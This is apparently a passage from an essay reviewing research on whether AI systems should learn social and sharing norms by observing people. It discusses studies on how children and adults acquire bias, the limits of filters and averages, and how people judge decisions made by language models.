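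The researchers also trained four networks to imitate the human players. None performed as well as the network that had learned from the model with the principles. The one trained only on the best rounds did worse than the other three, probably because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot learn the logic of human coordination by imitating trajectories and needs an explicit representation of the norms.

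The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the imitators had no way to extract the principles from the recordings of people playing. The recordings must have contained the information, because the principles came from them. The researchers used scores to compare good rounds with bad ones, much as a newcomer uses sanctions to tell which conduct to avoid. An imitator that copies every round has no indication of which ones to avoid.

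The comparison was also hard for the imitators to win, because a perfect imitator of average players would play like an average player, and the network with the principles played better than that. Its higher score is evidence that people often coordinate badly under time pressure, and the imitators may still have learned how people really behave. All the networks received the same ten inputs, so the gap cannot be due to differences in those inputs. But the language model whose decisions one of the networks copied was given more, including running measures of uncertainty and selfishness, and advice on when to speed up or give way.

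Yang and colleagues did not test IRL, but they trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one to maximise its own score and one with extra rewards for following the principles. The second agent achieved the highest combined score of all. However, its reward function also included both players' welfare and put twice as much weight on avoiding collisions, so the principles may not fully explain the result.

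It is also doubtful whether the three principles are social norms. The players had no way to object to one another, and nobody measured what the players thought others ought to do. Anyone who wants points has a reason to make their intentions clear and to let the better-placed player go first, even if nobody would disapprove if they didn't. The principles are therefore closer to conventions, which a learner can discover from success and failure without seeing a sanction.

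## Whose behaviour to learn from, and when not to copy it

Most methods that learn from conduct take it for granted that the people a machine watches are worth learning from. Oliveira and colleagues defend this by comparing the machine to a child. In steps, their argument runs:

1. Norms and values differ between communities.
2. Children learn those of their own community by observing the people around them.
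3. Learning this way serves children well.
4. An AI system that works in a community should therefore learn from it in the same way.

They leave the third step unstated, but without it, the way children learn is no reason to build machines that learn the same way. They want to avoid the alternative, a single code for everybody, whether designers write it by hand or a language model learns it from the internet.

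Norms differ between communities, though some may hardly vary. Children in five countries almost always disapproved of keeping everything, so a machine may not need to observe the local community to learn that norm.

Children learn from observation, correction and instruction, and they are selective about whom they copy. Lew-Levy and colleagues mention an experiment in which 14-month-old German infants were more likely to imitate speakers of their own language, and another in which five-year-olds who saw an outsider do something tended to do the opposite. A machine has no family or mother tongue to guide this selection, so somebody has to choose whom it learns from.

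Whether copying serves children well depends on what counts as a benefit. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, showed three-year-olds films of four adults who opened a box by a roundabout method and a fifth who used a much quicker one. Even when the four praised the quicker method, children tried the roundabout one first on an average of 2.9 of 3 boxes. However, only eleven children watched each version of the film, and praising a new method does not imply that the usual one is wrong. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Group conquers efficacy*, let Chinese children copy either an outsider who always got a music box to play or a member of their own group who failed half the time. More six-year-olds copied the member of their own group than the outsider, while four-year-olds showed no such preference.

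These children accepted a worse method, but copying may have helped them belong. A child who will live among the same people for years has good reason to act as they do. A machine gains nothing from belonging, so any benefit has to go to the people around it. The case for having machines copy a community therefore also depends on people being better off with machines that behave as they do. That is often plausible, because familiar behaviour is easier to predict and because designers would not be imposing their own customs on everybody else. It is least plausible where the community treats some people badly.

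### How children catch prejudice

Andrew Meltzoff, who helped develop the proposal for AI, has also studied how children pick up prejudice by watching adults. In *“Catching” Social Bias*, Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson (2017) showed 67 four- and five-year-olds a thirty-second video in which two adults each greeted the same two women, and one of the adults gave both women the same toy. The adults used the same words with both women, but smiled and leaned towards one and scowled and leaned away from the other.

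Afterwards, 67% of the children preferred the woman who had received the smiles, and 66% wanted her to have a toy. They were also more likely to use the name she gave an unfamiliar object (63%). The researchers left out children who had not noticed whom the adults preferred, and including them weakened the effects slightly.

A second experiment, with 81 children, tested whether the bias would spread to a friend from the same colour group as one of the women. When the two women's friends used an object differently, 62% of the children copied the friend of the woman who had received the smiles. Only 56% said they liked this friend better, which could easily be chance. These results are weaker than the University of Washington (2016) suggests when it says that the children favoured her. In a later study by the same three researchers, the two adults in the video came from different fictitious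 places. The University of Georgia's *Nonverbal signals can create bias against larger groups* reports that children preferred to interact with other people from the favoured adult's place.

Children can also be biased without copying anyone. *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments* notes that three-year-olds favour their own group even when an adult has assigned them to it arbitrarily. But in an early study, both Black and White children attributed more good qualities to a white doll. Favouring their own group cannot explain the Black children's response, which they had presumably learned from the society around them.

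Adults can also pick up a bias by watching others, and they can mistake the source of what they have learned. In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, Schultner, Lindström and colleagues (2024) had people watch a demonstrator who repeatedly chose between players from two groups, hoping that the chosen player would share a point. The groups shared equally often, but the demonstrator had read flattering stereotypes about one and unflattering stereotypes about the other. The observers came to prefer the same group without having read the stereotypes. When the researchers used only the more biased demonstrators, who chose the favoured group 63% of the time, observers then chose it 61% of the time. They also believed that its members had shared more.

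The researchers explain this with a learning rule that has two sources of value:

Q ← Q + η · (R − Q) + κ · (A − Q)

Q is the value an observer places on a player. R is 1 if the player shares and 0 if not, and A is 1 when the demonstrator chooses that player. Suppose η is 0.2, κ is 0.1 and Q starts at 0.5. A chosen player's value rises to 0.65 after sharing and falls to 0.45 after refusing. Without the last term, those values would be 0.6 and 0.4. Being chosen therefore leaves a player's value higher than sharing or refusing alone would, and the observer credits the player with the difference.

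A machine could avoid this mistake by recording separately who was chosen and who shared. But an IRL agent that looked only for a reward to explain the demonstrator's choices might treat choosing one group as valuable in itself.

The bias could also pass from machines back to people. In another of the experiments, observers acquired it even when they believed a computer was selecting players at random.

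### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method could teach a machine stereotypes and discrimination. They suggest monitoring what the machine learns from and what it does, and blocking anything discriminatory or contrary to the law or principles of the society where it operates. They have not tested these safeguards.

Much of what children absorb is harder for a filter to detect than an insult. Scientific American's *How Kids Catch Our Social Biases* describes an experiment in which White children watched a White adult speak to a Black person in friendly or neutral words but with hostile body language. The children came to dislike the Black person whichever words the adult used. A filter that checked only a transcript would have let the friendly version through.

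Bias is sometimes visible only across many acts. *How Children Acquire Racial Biases* (Meltzoff and Gilliam, 2024) cites US government figures from 2016 in which Black children made up 19% of preschoolers but received 47% of suspensions. In a study it describes, 117 early educators watched videos of four children playing and looked for "challenging behaviors". None of the children misbehaved, but the educators spent more time looking at the Black children, especially the boy. Meltzoff and Gilliam argue that classmates notice such attention and learn from it. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A filter that examined one glance or one suspension at a time would find little to block, so it would have to compare how often each group received them.

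Checking a machine's behaviour is easier than checking a child's, because a tester can give the machine the same case a thousand times and change only the name or race of the person involved. If the test finds a bias, telling the machine to disregard race may not be enough. In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, people's choices reflected a stereotype even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. Machines may follow such an instruction better or worse than people do.

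A filter also needs a standard, and a community that discriminates cannot supply one through its conduct. If designers rely on local law, the filter will pass whatever the law allows, and in Huckleberry Finn's world the law would have sent Jim back to slavery. If they rely on principles that hold everywhere, they have written a short universal code. That may be right, but it means that the machine cannot learn by observation alone.

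### The average and the people in it

Even in a community without prejudice, average behaviour can differ from the norm. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a formula from economics that separates the two. With the letters changed, the value of giving g to someone else when the norm is to give n is:

U = x − k · (n − g)², if g is less than n

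In this formula, x is what the giver keeps and k is how much the giver cares about following the norm, n. Someone with 10 coins who gives g keeps 10 − g, and the best gift is n − 1/(2k). If the norm is 5 and k is 0.25, the best gift is 3. If the norm is 4 and k is 0.5, the best gift is also 3. A machine that saw everybody give 3 could not distinguish between these two norms, and might infer that the norm was 3.

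A group's average may also describe individual members poorly. In the cooking game, a player's ethnic group explained little of the variation in sharing. An assistant that set its generosity by a user's ethnic label would be applying a stereotype, even if it had measured the group's average correctly. For a user with one Latino and one White parent, it could average the weights it had learned from the two groups, but nothing suggests that this person's values lie halfway between them.

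One response is to learn separate weights for each person, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do. Their algorithms can learn from demonstrations and from comparisons, in which someone says which of two courses of action is better. In their route-choice simulation, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. If the quickest road is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether speed or safety matters more to them.

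*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle course, with an algorithm that groups agents with similar preferences and learns a set of value weights and a policy for each group. If half of Anna's class shares equally and the other half keeps everything, the algorithm could represent both outlooks instead of averaging them into one that no child holds. But the evaluation used only artificial societies. Real people may not fall into neat groups, and may weigh values differently at home and at work.

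Learning individual values also makes prejudice harder to deal with. If Ben thinks he should keep all the sweets, an accurate model of Ben will reproduce that view. Norms exist partly to restrain what individuals would otherwise choose, so a machine that serves Ben still has to know what the other children expect of him. When the children disagree, somebody must decide how to combine their views, however accurately the machine has estimated each one.

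### A machine is not another child in the class

In the formula above, people give less than the norm because they want to keep something for themselves. A machine that divides ten coins between two other people keeps nothing, so even a slight concern for the norm should lead it to follow the norm exactly. If it copies people who give 3 when they think 5 is right, it copies the effect of a motive it doesn't have. But when the machine acts for Anna, the coins it keeps are hers, and she may want it to be no more generous than she is.

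Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people judge a decision differently when a language model makes it instead of a person. In the first experiment, 1,153 British adults rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game, where either a person or a language model acting for that person made the split. In the second, 1,505 American adults rated the rejection of offers in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common rating, so the experiments measured something close to Bicchieri's normative expectations. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The table shows how ratings changed when a model took a person's place. Asterisks mark statistically reliable differences.

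| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model makes the split | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 7 | −0.10* | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and models. But they rated it lower when a model made it, which suggests that they partly object to handing over the decision at all. About twice as many participants thought giving away everything was most appropriate for a model as thought so for a person. They had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf, so they may be more willing to let machines enforce fairness than decide how to split things.

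People also found it more acceptable to turn down a model's generous offers than a person's, perhaps because refusing a model hurts nobody's feelings. To learn any of this, a machine would need to see how people respond to machines, not just to one another.

What people expect also depends on the machine's job. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a chatbot that refuses to talk to a lonely, depressed user about personal matters. The refusal seems out of line from a wellness app but reasonable from a maths tutor. Expectations also differ between kinds of machine. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and their views of how far the systems were moral agents varied considerably. "How people expect AI to behave" is therefore too broad a target for learning.

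A machine also has less at stake than a child. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that giving a machine a negative score, or even disconnecting it, is not punishment in the human sense, because the machine does not suffer the consequences as a person would. A machine can still learn from penalties what people object to. But we trust other people partly because they have something to lose. With a machine, that part of our trust has to rest on the people who build and use it.

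Finally, a child grows up in one or a few communities, while one AI system may serve thousands at once. Suppose a German child catches nine cubes and a Samburu child catches three, and they ask a machine to divide twelve treats. German children usually divide in proportion to the catch and Samburu children ignore it, so watching each community separately would not settle what is fair between them. Serving many communities also creates an opportunity for abuse. Oliveira and colleagues warn that bad actors could use a machine that mimics people's cultural identity to win their trust on a large scale.

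### What people do, what they call right and what they would endorse

Suppose the children in Anna's class usually give away two sweets out of six and say that three is right. If they knew that Ben had missed lunch, they would agree after some thought that he should get four. A machine that shares sweets on their behalf could aim to give away two, three or four.

The best reason to learn from people's behaviour is that it contains knowledge nobody can put into words, such as how much eye contact is polite. It also shows what people will give up to uphold a rule, which talk does not. Where the main aim is to avoid getting in one another's way, as at a crossing or in a queue, a newcomer mostly needs to know what people do. Behaviour is a poorer guide to sharing because it includes people's lapses and prejudices.

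People's stated views about what is right leave out many of the lapses in their behaviour. Researchers can also ask people directly about a machine in a particular role, as Niszczota and Antoniou did, rather than guess from how people treat one another. But stated views can be for show, or too simple. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared what language models judged right, what they predicted people would do and what they chose themselves. The models judged fairness to be right but expected loyalty to sway people, and their own choices followed their judgements. The paper warns that advice from such models may seem detached from how people live. Someone who protects a brother at a stranger's expense may be giving in to temptation, or may have a view about family that they would still hold after careful thought.

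The case for learning from what people would endorse on reflection is strongest when they are mistaken about the facts. Schultner's observers chose the favoured group and sincerely reported that its members shared more. A machine that learned from their choices or their words would have learned their bias. Many of the observers would presumably have dropped the bias if they had seen the true sharing rates, since they were trying to earn money.

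But nobody can observe what people would think under better conditions. Whoever decides which facts to show them and when they have thought for long enough can influence the answer. People may also still disagree after careful reflection, as they might about the brother.

For a machine that divides things between people, the best starting point seems to be what those people say it should do. Designers can then correct those views where they depend on a belief that someone can check, such as which group shares more. Where people disagree for other reasons, asking them is safer than guessing what they would conclude.
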